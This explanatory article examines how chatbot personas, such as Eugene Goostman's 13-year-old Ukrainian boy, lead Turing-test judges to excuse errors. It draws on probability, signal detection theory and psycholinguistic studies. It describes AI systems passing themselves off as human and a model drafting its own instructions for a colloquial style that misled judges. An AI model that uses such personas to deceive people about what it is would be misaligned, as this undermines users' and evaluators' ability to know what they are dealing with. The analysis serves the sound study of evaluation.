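# How a system's persona lowers evaluators' standards in conversational tests

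## What is a persona, and what are judges asked to decide?

In a conversational test, people exchange typed messages with a computer program and then judge it. In the best-known example, the Turing test, they decide whether the other party is a human or a machine. In other tests, they score a program's replies or choose between two programs. Many programs in these tests present themselves as a particular person, such as a child, a foreigner, a psychiatric patient, or a teenager who spends too long online. This identity is the program's persona. It can affect the verdict both by changing what the program says and by giving judges a reason to excuse mistakes.

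In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks the chatbot how many legs a camel has. It replies "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" with a smiley, then remarks that it doesn't know Aaronson's specialty. It is hard to see how an adult English speaker who understood the question could give this answer. But the makers of Eugene Goostman wrote the program as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and from a boy like that the same line could pass for cheek or shaky English. Real 13-year-olds know how many legs a camel has, so the persona doesn't make the answer likely, but it does offer an explanation other than "this is a machine". Aaronson had no use for that explanation because he knew he was talking to a program, but a judge who doesn't know might well accept it.

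### Persona

A persona is the identity a system presents in conversation, which can include an age, nationality, occupation or temperament. Researchers build personas for a language model (a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it) by assigning it invented demographics, an occupation and a biography, as *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes.

Most personas are invented, unlike "clones" or "digital twins", which imitate one living individual. Wellyanto and colleagues tested a clone by having people chat with it and with someone they knew, so those judges could compare every message with what they knew of the real person. A judge chatting with a made-up boy from Odesa can only compare him with a general idea of what such boys are like, and for most judges that idea is probably loose enough to fit many odd answers.

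How the judge learns of the persona matters. Organisers may announce it beforehand, so that the judge reads every line as the words of a child. The organisers of a 2014 contest at the Royal Society in London, which Eugene Goostman won, did this only to a small extent. According to *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015), they told judges nothing about the individual witnesses (the hidden humans and machines) but warned them that the humans might include children. The warning was meant as a courtesy, but it also made it seem normal for a witness to be a child.

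A judge may also learn the persona during the chat. One judge at that contest asked a witness's gender about two minutes in and was told "young boy", then asked his age about two minutes later and was told 13. The judge had read the earlier replies without this information, but the organisers let judges reread the whole transcript before deciding, so a persona revealed late could still excuse an early mistake. In most of the ten conversations that Warwick and Shah print, the program never reveals the basis of its character.

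A persona can also exist only in the system's instructions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave language models a prompt (written instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) telling them to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Nobody told the judges about this person. They saw the slang, and may or may not have pictured a teenager typing it. Such a persona can succeed without any judge forming a belief about who is typing, so its success is poor evidence that judges were being forgiving.

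### The formats

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) introduces the original version of the Turing test as an "imitation game" played by three people. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. The machine is therefore judged against the man's record of deceiving interrogators, not against a fixed percentage.

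Most later testers dropped the man-and-woman game but kept the three participants. In a three-party test, the judge talks to two witnesses, one human and one machine, and must pick the human. Jones and Bergen ran theirs on a split screen for five minutes, with a median of eight messages per game, after which the judge chose a witness, stated a level of confidence and gave a reason. The pass rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine over the real person, and guessing would give 50 per cent. General leniency doesn't help the machine, because a judge who finds both witnesses perfectly believable still has to reject one. An excuse for the machine's flaws helps only if it leads the judge to find the machine more convincing than the person.

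The two-party test, in which the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human, also goes back to Turing, to a discussion that the BBC broadcast in January 1952 (Turing Digital Archive, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*). There Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury of people who were not experts on machines, and the machine had to fool a "considerable portion" of them. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, call this the "jury-service" version.

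In a two-party test, the judge talks to only one witness and has to compare it with a mental picture of how people type. A generous judge could call every witness human, so the pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often real people pass. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports one such test. Judges took GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for human in 54 per cent of conversations. They took ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, for human in 22 per cent, and actual humans in 67 per cent. GPT-4 was 13 points below the human rate, a gap that its near-even score would not show on its own.

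Jones and Bergen expect the three-party format to be harder for machines, because the judge can compare the two witnesses directly and knows that exactly one is human. They note that judges in earlier three-party tests identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. Those experiments used different judges and set-ups, so the format can't explain all of the difference. If a persona works by getting judges to make allowances, I would still expect it to help most in the two-party test, where the judge has no real person to compare the machine with.

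The wording of the question can affect how well judges do. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by a model. On some trials people had to pick the human's answer, and on others the AI's. These tasks are logically the same, since finding one answer identifies the other. But with GPT-5, people's sensitivity (a measure of how well they can tell two sources apart, where zero is guessing) was 0.77 when they looked for the AI and only 0.27 when they looked for the human. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, 1.36 against 1.10. Judges in three-party tests are usually asked which one is human, the question people answered worse in this experiment.

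Some tests have judges rate a witness on a scale. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, did so for years; Shah (2009) recalls that one judge gave the winning program of 2003 a "4=probably a human". The labels on the scale give the explicit standard, and the judge has to supply the rest. The 2014 score sheet had judges mark each witness as human, machine or unsure, and then score any machine out of 100 for how humanlike its conversation was. One judge marked Eugene Goostman as a machine and gave it 100. Perhaps the judge misread the sheet, or thought the conversation was flawless but had another reason to suspect a machine.

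Judges can also score single answers, as they did when the Loebner Prize chose its finalists in 2018. In the transcripts from AISB (2018), the British AI society that ran the contest by then, one program scored 2 for an answer that ended by saying its favourite artist was a secret. The same program scored 0 for an answer about basketball when asked what you hold when you shake hands. Both replies dodge the question, but I assume the first scored higher because a person might say it.

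Public websites known as chatbot arenas rank language models by pairwise votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed systems and votes for the better one. Users decide what "better" means, and may care about accuracy, tone or just length. They know both systems are machines, so they aren't trying to spot one, and a persona can't win by passing as human. It may still charm users or lower their expectations.

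### Turing's forecast and the 30 per cent mark

The number people most often attach to the Turing test, 30 per cent, comes from a prediction Turing made in 1950. He wrote that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would pick correctly at most 70 per cent of the time. The interrogator would therefore be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time.

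Contest organisers made fooling 30 per cent of the judges the pass mark. Strickland (2008) reports in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* that no program in one contest managed this. Before the 2014 event, the University of Reading announced in *Computer or human* (2014) that a computer passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time, and that the best result until then was 29 per cent, in 2012. Warwick and Shah, who ran these contests, present the rule as a simpler version of Turing's sentence.

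I don't think Turing's forecast was meant as a pass mark. It predicts how far machines would have come by about 2000, and Turing goes on to defend such conjectures as useful. In *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber points out that a judge who can't tell human from machine is right 50 per cent of the time, so a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time is still telling them apart. He adds that ELIZA had arguably fulfilled the forecast decades earlier. In the organisers' defence, Turing's paper offers no other percentage, and a "considerable portion" of a jury sounds like less than half. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the scoring as disputed, with some accounts using the forecast, others asking the machine to beat chance, and others going back to the comparison with the man-and-woman game.

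A test's result depends on how organisers count the verdicts as well as where they set the pass mark. In 2014, ten of the 30 judges who talked to Eugene Goostman failed to identify it as a machine, which gives the famous 33 per cent. But Warwick and Shah's review of the ten verdicts shows that only six of those judges called it human, and the other four were unsure. An unsure judge hasn't mistaken a machine for a human, so under the rule the university had announced, Goostman would have scored 20 per cent and failed.

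A low pass mark and a generous way of counting verdicts both help a program whose persona gives judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. The program can fail with two out of three judges and still pass, and some of the remaining judges only need to be unsure, thinking something like "Maybe he's just a kid."

Most recent studies use chance as the criterion. In a Finnish test, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges could also stay undecided, and the model would pass if they identified it no better than chance. It passed, with 17 of 36 final verdicts correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided. Chance is a much higher bar than 30 per cent, but a test with few games or inattentive judges will also fail to find a difference. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA. Their judges picked it over the real human only 23 per cent of the time, so they could spot a weak program.

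### Humanlikeness, competence and appeal

A judge can be asked to assess a system's humanlikeness, competence or appeal. Humanlikeness is how much the system behaves like a person. Competence is how much it knows and how well it understands and reasons, measured against a fixed standard such as the right answer. Appeal is how much the judge likes talking to it, or whether the judge would choose it over another system.

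Turing hoped that humanlikeness would serve as evidence of competence. This was reasonable in 1950, when a machine that could discuss chess and poetry would have been remarkable. Judges today rarely test for competence. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games probed knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent of games and made small talk in 61 per cent. They mostly explained their verdicts by citing style and conversational flow, and one chose a witness because its error made it "feel more human".

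Judges have mistaken both pleasant and unpleasant programs for humans. Warwick and Shah remark that the judge in one of the 2014 conversations seems to have enjoyed talking to Eugene Goostman more than to the real human. This judge called the program a teenager and the human a machine. But some of Jones and Bergen's judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was unpleasant, including one who didn't think an AI would be so rude.

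An example from Turing's paper shows how a persona can raise one of these judgments and lower another. One of his specimen questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is too low by 100. If a program gave that answer in the persona of a schoolboy who hates maths, someone marking competence would give it nothing. Someone judging humanlikeness might well count the slow, slightly wrong answer in its favour. Someone deciding which of two programs to keep using would probably be annoyed, unless the schoolboy was funny. If the persona were instead a brisk accountant who replied at once with 105721, the program would get full marks for competence, but a judge looking for a human would have grounds for suspicion.

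## How can a persona stop an error from counting against a system?

An error counts against a witness only to the extent that machines make it more often than people do. A persona can change which people the judge has in mind when making that comparison. An answer that a camel has three legs is weaker evidence of a machine if the judge imagines a foreign 13-year-old typing it rather than an adult.

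### The arithmetic of an excuse

A judge can put a number on this by dividing the chance that a human of the claimed kind would make the error by the chance that a machine would make it. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the odds that the judge gave to "human" before seeing the error gives the odds afterwards:

odds of a human afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the error from a human of the claimed kind ÷ chance of the error from a machine)

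Turing used this rule to break ciphers during the Second World War. He called it the factor principle in his wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015, typeset edition). In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure, and two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men. Learning that a man died in bed then multiplies the odds that he died of heart failure by 8/3, which raises the probability from 20 to 40 per cent.

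Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge starts at even odds and the witness makes an error that 2 per cent of adults and 40 per cent of machines would make. The likelihood ratio is 2/40, or 1/20, so the chance that the witness is human falls from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the witness has mentioned being 13 and foreign, and 20 per cent of such children would make the error, the ratio becomes 20/40. The same error then leaves a 33 per cent chance that the witness is human, about seven times as high.

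Even with the excuse, the error hurts the witness, who stood at 50 per cent before making it. It would help only if people of the claimed kind made it more often than machines do, and judges sometimes believe that they do. In the Finnish test that GPT-5.2 passed, one judge picked a witness as human because of a missing comma and a word that translates roughly as "gonna". *Cultural Competence in Context* reports that judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 rounds of questioning. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The model was following instructions it had drafted itself, which called for incomplete sentences, everyday expressions and the habits of someone used to typing quickly on a phone. The judges probably had a fair idea of how Finns write, but they wrongly assumed that a machine would rarely write that way.

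### The claim is evidence too

The judge who arrived at 33 per cent did not consider that humans and machines may claim to be foreign 13-year-olds at very different rates, which would make the claim itself evidence. Suppose 5 per cent of human witnesses make this claim, because few foreign children take part in these tests, and 50 per cent of machines do, because their makers have found it useful.

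With 1,000 human and 1,000 machine witnesses, 50 humans and 500 machines make the claim. Of these, 20 per cent of the humans (10) and 40 per cent of the machines (200) make the error. A judge who has heard the claim and seen the error is therefore talking to a human in 10 cases out of 210, or about 5 per cent, the same as if the persona had never come up.

| What the judge takes into account | Humans | Machines | Ratio | Chance of a human, from even odds |
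| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The error, if human witnesses are adults | 2% | 40% | 1/20 | 5% |
| The error, if the human would be a foreign 13-year-old | 20% | 40% | 1/2 | 33% |
| The persona claim alone | 5% | 50% | 1/10 | 9% |
| The claim and the error together | 1% | 20% | 1/20 | 5% |

Turing's paper measures evidence in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. The error lowers the odds that a witness is human by 13 decibans if the witness presents as an adult, but by only 3 if it presents the persona. Claiming the persona lowers the odds by another 10. These changes cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen here. If 1 per cent of human witnesses presented the persona, the chance of a human would drop to about 1 per cent, and the machine would have done better to make its mistake as an adult. If the persona were equally common among humans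 and machines, claiming it would not change the odds, and the chance of a human would be 33 per cent.

Turing multiplies the factors for several pieces of evidence, assuming they are independent once one knows which theory is true. That assumption fails here because foreign children make the error more often than other human witnesses, so the second factor has to use the error rate among humans who make the claim. The example also assumes those humans are honest, but an adult volunteer might pretend to be a child for fun and would then make few of a child's mistakes.

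Excusing a witness's errors because of its persona is sound when the judge has good reason to think the persona is true. A teacher can safely excuse errors in the English of a newly arrived 13-year-old, because the school has records of the pupil's age and arrival. The same goes for a Turing test in which the organisers guarantee that every human witness is a foreign 13-year-old. The machine then has to pass as such a child, and the judge should expect a child's errors from the human. Without that guarantee, the judge has only the witness's claim, which a machine can make as easily as a child can. Accepting the claim without question is then a mistake, and a large one if machines make it much more often than people do.

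Research on reasoning suggests how judges could make this mistake. In eight studies reported in *Belief digitization*, by Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), people learned about two hypotheses, one more plausible than the other. They acknowledged that the less plausible one might be true, but ignored it when making predictions. Murphy, Chen and Ross, in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, found much the same using sets of coloured shapes supposedly drawn by different children. Participants saw, for example, that one child had drawn most of the squares and another child a few. When they had to guess the colour of a new square, most considered only the likelier child's drawings. Asking them to write down a probability for every child raised the share of answers that used more than one child's drawings from 34 to 69 per cent.

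A judge who has settled on "probably a boy" may likewise read the rest of the chat as a boy's and forget that a machine could be posing as one. But this helps the machine only if the judge first believed the claim to be a boy. In the invented example, that claim alone makes a machine ten times as likely as a human, so a judge who took it into account and then treated the more likely answer as certain would settle on "machine".

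People tend to believe what others tell them. *Inferring others' hidden thoughts* (2016) treats this tendency as a reasonable guess when people have little other information. In its experiment, participants who heard that most speakers would lie leaned towards judging statements to be lies when the speakers' behaviour gave no useful clues. Judges who know how often chatbots play children may therefore be harder to convince.

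Claiming to be foreign could backfire. In research on lie detection, *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception* describes an emerging tendency to judge second-language speakers as lying and native speakers as truthful. A judge who suspects a stranger of lying may not suspect that the stranger is a machine, but the finding gives reason to doubt that judges always sympathize with a foreign persona.

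### Words, beliefs and questions

A persona's total effect on a test is the system's pass rate with the persona minus its pass rate without it. Evaluators' allowances can explain only part of that difference, because a persona also changes the conversation.

The output effect comes from what the system writes. A model playing a bored teenager sends short messages, which leave fewer facts to get wrong, and it has an excuse to dodge hard questions. The change in style can make the system seem more or less human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges often cited a machine's slang and abbreviations as their reason for calling it human, but others called a witness a machine because of excessive informality or affectations that sounded forced.

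The framing effect occurs when people judge the same words differently because they believe something different about the speaker. Allowances are one example, and researchers can look for them by showing people identical text with different descriptions of who wrote it.

Judges may also ask a supposed child different questions than they would ask a supposed adult. They might ask about school and pets and skip arithmetic. This questioning effect can protect a weak program even from a judge who would forgive no errors, because the judge never asks the question that the program would get wrong.

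Some evidence supports the first step, that people adapt their language to the partner they imagine. Cowan, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *What's in an accent?*, had 34 people, nearly all of them Irish, name pictures for a partner in another room. The researchers introduced the partner as Irish or American, and as a person or a computer, but every reply was a recording. Participants used American words, such as "elevator" for a lift, 23.8 per cent of the time with an American partner and 8.9 per cent with an Irish one. Whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer made no reliable difference. The sample was small, and only 7 of the 18 test pictures produced usable answers. Choosing a word for a lift is also very different from deciding what to ask a suspected chatbot.

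Evidence from Turing tests suggests that the questions judges ask affect their verdicts. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges identified the human most reliably when they tested the witness with a bizarre remark or tried "jailbreaks", messages meant to make a model abandon its instructions. The judges chose their own tactics, so the better judges may simply have preferred odd ones. But if the tactics themselves help, a child persona that makes them seem unkind would raise the machine's pass rate.

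The output, framing and questioning effects may not add up to the persona's total effect. A persona can excuse an error only if the system makes one, so the size of the framing effect depends on what the system writes. Faultless, learned prose might look more suspicious from a supposed 13-year-old than from an adult. A live conversation mixes these effects, so separating the influence of the system's words from that of the evaluator's beliefs about it requires an experiment that varies each independently.

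### Sensitivity and criterion

A rising pass rate can mean that judges have become worse at telling humans from machines, or that they have become more willing to answer "human". Signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, distinguishes between these two explanations.

In this model, each conversation leaves the judge with an impression of how human the witness seemed, which we can picture as a point on a scale. Human witnesses land higher on average than systems, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the groups overlap completely, d′ is zero and the judge can only guess. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the judge answers "human".

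Nobody can observe the impressions directly, so researchers work back from the verdicts. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of vision, gives the usual formula, which for a Turing test becomes:

d′ = z(share of humans judged human) − z(share of machines judged human)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The same study notes that people can move their criterion to suit the rewards and penalties for different answers. A judge who would hate to call a real child a machine has a reason to set that criterion low.

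Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a judge identifies 70 per cent of humans and 50 per cent of machines as human. The formula gives a d′ of about 0.5. If the judge becomes more generous and identifies 85 per cent of humans and 70 per cent of machines as human, d′ is still about 0.5. The machines' pass rate has risen by 20 points, although the judge is just as good at telling them from people. Lie detection has a similar problem. As *Deceptively simple* explains, someone who tends to believe everybody will get a high percentage correct if most of the statements are true.

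The output effect mainly changes sensitivity, because it makes the machine's conversations more or less like human ones. The questioning effect also changes sensitivity, because some questions reveal more than others. General leniency, such as a judge might show after hearing that some witnesses could be children, shifts the criterion. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that a bias towards answering "human" shifts the criterion for all texts alike and can't make human texts look more machine-like than machine texts.

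The framing effect can appear in the criterion or in measured sensitivity, depending on whether both parties have the persona or only the machine does. If an experimenter labels both human and machine texts "foreign 13-year-old" and judges forgive both equally, only the criterion moves. In a contest, perhaps only the machine claims the persona. The allowance then raises the judge's impression of the machine but not of the human, so the averages move closer together and measured sensitivity falls, even though the judge might be as perceptive as ever. This one-sided allowance can help a machine even in a three-party test.

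A judge who also counted the persona claim as evidence would move the criterion back and demand a more convincing conversation from anyone who made the claim. It is hard to know whether people would correct by the right amount. Laubrock gave language models a base rate (how common each kind of author was) and had them judge whether German texts were written by humans or AI. The models adjusted less than an ideal judge would have before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and most of them adjusted too much afterwards. All of these judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't show which way people would err.

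Verdicts also can't show how a judge reached them. According to *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, another study of vision, choices alone can't distinguish a moved criterion from a change in how the evidence looks to the observer. After a witness says he is 13, one judge might notice his bad grammar and forgive it while another hardly notices it, and both could reach the same verdict.

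### Clues that judges don't use

Low sensitivity could mean either that the text contains too little information to identify its author or that the judge doesn't use the information it contains. Zhao and colleagues set out to distinguish these explanations in the experiment on short-story answers, in which 3,824 human judges each made one choice.

To measure the information in the text, they trained a statistical model on 12 features of the answers, including length, punctuation, typing errors and repetition. Its accuracy at telling which answer came from a human was 0.983 with GPT-4's answers and 0.925 with GPT-5's, where 0.5 would be guessing. GPT-5 wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, but it still left plenty of clues. Human judges did much worse with them:

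| Judges and texts | d′ when looking for the AI's answer | d′ when looking for the human's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, GPT-4's answers | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People, GPT-5's answers | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, its own generation's answers | 2.09 | 2.01 |

The bottom row shows GPT-5's results on the same pairs that the people saw. GPT-5 was far better at identifying the human, so most of the people's difficulty can't have come from a lack of information.

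The clues people relied on partly explain this. GPT-4's answers were longer than human ones, so length was a good way to identify them. GPT-5's answers no longer differed in length, but people still gave length substantial weight. They made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which did distinguish GPT-5 from humans. Frequent chatbot users were better than others at picking out GPT-5's answer, which is consistent with many people having an outdated idea of AI.

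The study did not manipulate personas. Nobody told the judges that an author was a child or a foreigner, or told the models to imitate anyone. The researchers also used only answers that showed a correct understanding of the story, which removed the comprehension errors that a childlike persona might excuse. The study's criterion is of little use here because it measures a preference for the first or second answer, not a readiness to say "human".

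Researchers can use the method to tell how a persona is working. A persona that made GPT-5 drop commas and misspell words might remove some of the clues, which would make the statistical model less accurate. If the persona worked only by making judges more forgiving, the model's accuracy would stay the same while the judges' verdicts changed. Typing errors were a sign of a human in this experiment, but a language model told to make them could mislead judges, as colloquial language did in Finland.

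People overlook clues in live conversation as well. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into three-member text chats in which some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards the participants said whether each teammate was human or AI, or that they weren't sure. They labelled 31.7 per cent of the AI agents as AI, but also 27.6 per cent of the humans, so their ability to tell the two apart (d′ = 0.117) was not reliably different from zero. A statistical model using features of the dialogue identified the AI in 95.3 per cent of groups with two humans and one AI. The participants had no warning that AI might be present, so their performance probably understates what a Turing test judge, who is looking for it, could do.

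Yan and colleagues also gave the agents either a supportive or a contrarian manner, roughly the closest thing to a persona in this experiment. People noticed the difference and trusted the supportive agents more, rating them 5.57 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.87 for the contrarian ones. But in groups of two humans and one AI, they were no better than chance at picking out either kind of agent.

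## Do people judge the same words differently when told who is speaking?

People judge the same words differently depending on what they believe about the speaker, though the difference is often small and can go either way. Much of the clearest evidence concerns foreigners. Readers and listeners excuse some of a foreigner's mistakes and miss others, but they also doubt some of what a foreigner says. In an experiment with a chatbot, people who had expected a "toddler" liked the service better than people who had expected a professional.

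### Shifting standards

Psychologist Monica Biernat's shifting standards theory offers one reason the same performance can earn different ratings. It holds that people rate someone against what they expect from that person's group, so "good" can mean "good for a beginner". *Contextualizing gender disparities in online teaching evaluations for professors* gives the example of leadership, where the same compliment may carry less weight for a woman than for a man if people think men lead better.

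The theory makes different predictions for subjective and objective scales. A teacher may call a page of English good if told that a 13-year-old learner wrote it, and poor if told that an adult native speaker did, because the meaning of these subjective labels depends on the group being judged. A count of grammatical errors means the same thing for both groups, as does a mark on an exam that children and adults both take. On objective scales like these, the learner's advantage should disappear. It may even become a disadvantage, since a teacher who expects learners to write badly may underestimate their level.

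A judge who gives a childlike chatbot a high score may still think little of its abilities, just as a teacher can call a child's page good without believing that the child writes better than an adult.

Judges in the 2014 Royal Society contest scored humanlike conversation out of 100. The scale was subjective, so each judge could decide what a 90 meant for a teenager. The choice between "human" and "machine" leaves less room for interpretation, because "human for a teenager" makes little sense. But a persona can still change what kind of person the judge has in mind.

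### What readers forgive

In *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers*, Fairchild and Papafragou (2018) tested for a framing effect with written sentences, so participants never had to make out an accent. They asked 114 American native speakers of English to rate sentences from 1 (makes no sense) to 5 (makes perfect sense). Before each set of 40 sentences, participants read a biography of the student who had supposedly spoken them. The two biographies matched except that Emma had moved to Delaware from Boston and had a strong Boston accent, while Yuqi had moved there from China and had a strong Chinese accent.

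The important sentences, such as "Some people have noses with two nostrils", were true but gave too little information. A listener could take this example to imply that other people's noses don't have two nostrils. Participants rated these sentences 3.02 on average when they were attributed to Yuqi and 2.85 when they were attributed to Emma. The gap is small, about an eighth of the standard deviation of the ratings.

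Participants did not rate Yuqi's false sentences, such as one claiming that all women are doctors, more leniently than Emma's, and they did not rate her ordinary true sentences higher either. Sixty other people had rated the two women as equally knowledgeable about the topics, so participants presumably blamed the odd use of "some" on Yuqi's English. If so, people excuse a foreign speaker's clumsy phrasing but not her factual errors. A witness who thinks that a camel has three legs would need another excuse, such as being young or cheeky.

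A second experiment, with 180 people, supports this reading. It added Peiyao, who also came from China but had no Chinese accent. Her under-informative sentences scored 2.73, which was not reliably different from Emma's 2.66, while Yuqi's scored 2.86. Coming from China raised a speaker's ratings little or not at all unless participants also had reason to think her English was weak.

The gap was wider in a third experiment, in which 110 people rated short passages. In some passages, the speaker said that some investments lost money, then added that in fact they all did. These passages scored 2.98 when the speaker was Yuqi and 2.53 when it was Emma. When the speaker said "only some" and then corrected it to "all", a flat contradiction, the speaker's identity made no reliable difference to the ratings.

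Some participants were much more forgiving than others. Those who most disliked the under-informative sentences from Emma made the largest allowance for Yuqi. Fairchild and Papafragou think these people pay more attention to what else a speaker could have said, and so to whether a non-native speaker would have known how to say it. But part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact, because anyone who happened to score Emma unusually low would tend to score Yuqi higher by comparison, even without making any allowance for her. *Flexible Expectations of Speaker Informativeness Shape Pragmatic Inference* also reports that only some people were more tolerant of non-native speakers.

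People may also explain an omission differently, besides rating it less harshly. Fairchild, Mathis and Papafragou (2020), in *Pragmatics and social meaning*, showed 126 people a picture of a young woman, then a refrigerator containing bananas, apples and pears. A friend asks her for a snack, and she replies that there are bananas and apples. Half the participants read that she was Emma from Boston and half that she was Yuqi from China. All of them then wrote why they thought she had left out the pears.

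| Why she didn't mention the pears | Emma | Yuqi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She had trouble with the language | 8% | 41% |
| She didn't see, recognise or remember them | 32% | 35% |
| She wanted to deceive her friend | 27% | 13% |
| She was being polite | 19% | 3% |
| She was saving face, or had another reason of her own | 14% | 8% |

In 76 per cent of their explanations for Yuqi, people said that she was unable to mention the pears, compared with 40 per cent for Emma. In later experiments, Fairchild and colleagues found that people were also more willing to give a second chance to a teacher who had left something out if the teacher was a non-native speaker.

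Weak chatbots dodge a lot of questions. A judge may suspect that a native speaker who dodges a question is hiding something, but may think that a foreigner just doesn't know a word, and ask an easier question. This leniency is probably more useful to a chatbot than an extra fifth of a point for an odd sentence.

### What listeners repair or miss

Listeners sometimes go beyond excusing an odd sentence and assume the speaker meant a more sensible one. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, played people sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked whether the daughter had received something. Taken literally, the sentence means that the candle received the daughter, so the answer is no. A listener who assumes that the speaker left out "to" before "the daughter" answers yes.

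Gibson and colleagues treat the listener as someone decoding a noisy message:

probability that the speaker intended a sentence, given the words heard ∝ probability that anyone would intend it × probability that it would come out as those words

This applies the likelihood-ratio reasoning about errors to what the speaker meant instead of what the speaker is. People talk about giving candles to daughters much more often than giving daughters to candles. If the speaker sounds foreign, a dropped "to" is also more likely, so both facts favour the sensible meaning.

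Two speakers recorded every test sentence with and without a heavy accent. One was an Israeli with near-native English, and the other was a native English speaker from Canada who put on a Hindi accent. The table gives the percentage of literal answers in the first three experiments, which had 840 listeners in total.

| Sentence heard | Israeli, no accent | Israeli, accent | Canadian, no accent | Canadian, accent |
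| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | 52.9 | 30.4 | 61.5 | 42.8 |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle | 75.5 | 53.3 | 78.8 | 66.6 |
| The businessman benefited the tax law | 69.3 | 56.6 | 80.8 | 62.3 |
| The tax law benefited from the businessman | 83.2 | 70.5 | 92.2 | 77.9 |
| The ball kicked the girl | 93.2 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| The girl was kicked by the ball | 94.2 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 95.3 |

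The accent lowered the share of literal answers by 12 to 23 percentage points in the first four rows but had no reliable effect in the last two. Adding or removing one small word corrects any of the first four sentences, but "The ball kicked the girl" needs two changes to become "The ball was kicked by the girl". Listeners seem to have thought that even a foreigner was unlikely to make an error that large.

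The results for the Canadian speaker matter for invented personas because listeners gave him the benefit of the doubt even though he was no more foreign than their neighbours. The effect appeared again for the same kinds of sentence in repeat experiments with 807 new listeners, although it was often smaller. For the sentence about the candle and the daughter, it was 12 points with the Israeli speaker and 4 with the Canadian.

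Mishearing doesn't explain these results. When 480 other people transcribed the speakers, they rarely made mistakes, even with the accents. Gibson and colleagues also describe a 1994 German experiment in which everyone read the same written sentences, but the experimenter who gave the instructions had a foreign accent for some readers and not for others. Readers who had met the experimenter with the accent more often misread an unusual word order as the common one. They had seen no mistakes in the sentences, and the experimenter hadn't claimed to have written them.

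Listeners who expect to correct what they hear may also listen less closely. In *Comprehending non-native speakers* (Lev-Ari, 2015), 85 students followed recorded instructions to click on pictures that shared a theme. In one set they clicked on a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, and then heard a word that could be "ferry" or "fairy". The screen showed a ferry and a mermaid, but no fairy. The mermaid fitted the theme of imaginary creatures but not the word. Students chose this kind of picture 36 per cent of the time when the speaker's first language was Mandarin and 25 per cent when it was English.

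Some students began to favour the context before they heard the word. Among those with good working memory, 41 per cent were already looking at the thematic picture when the Mandarin speaker began the word, compared with 24 per cent for the native speaker. Students with poorer working memory showed no reliable difference. Lev-Ari concludes that the students with good working memory were adjusting to what they expected of a foreigner, because an accent that was simply hard to understand should have given the others at least as much trouble. The students had also heard the Mandarin speaker deliberately make typical learners' mistakes in her introduction, such as "There have" for "There are", so the accent was not their only cue.

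Lev-Ari and Keysar (2012), in *Less detailed representation of non-native language*, found that people listening to a story were worse at noticing a changed word if the storyteller was a non-native speaker. But according to Lev-Ari, this difference vanished when the listeners were trying to memorise the sentences, so they could take in a non-native speaker's exact words when they had a reason to.

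Recordings of brain activity show a similar adjustment. When people hear a grammatical error, an electrical response called the P600 typically appears about 600 milliseconds after the word. *When One Person's Mistake Is Another's Standard Usage* (Hanulíková, van Alphen and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which Dutch students heard a Dutch woman and a Turkish woman make the same errors of grammatical gender. Turkish has no grammatical gender, and Turkish learners of Dutch often make such errors. The P600 appeared only when the Dutch woman made them. When either woman said something nonsensical, such as that a thick "evening" was put on a bed, the students showed the usual response to nonsense, so they were following what the Turkish woman meant.

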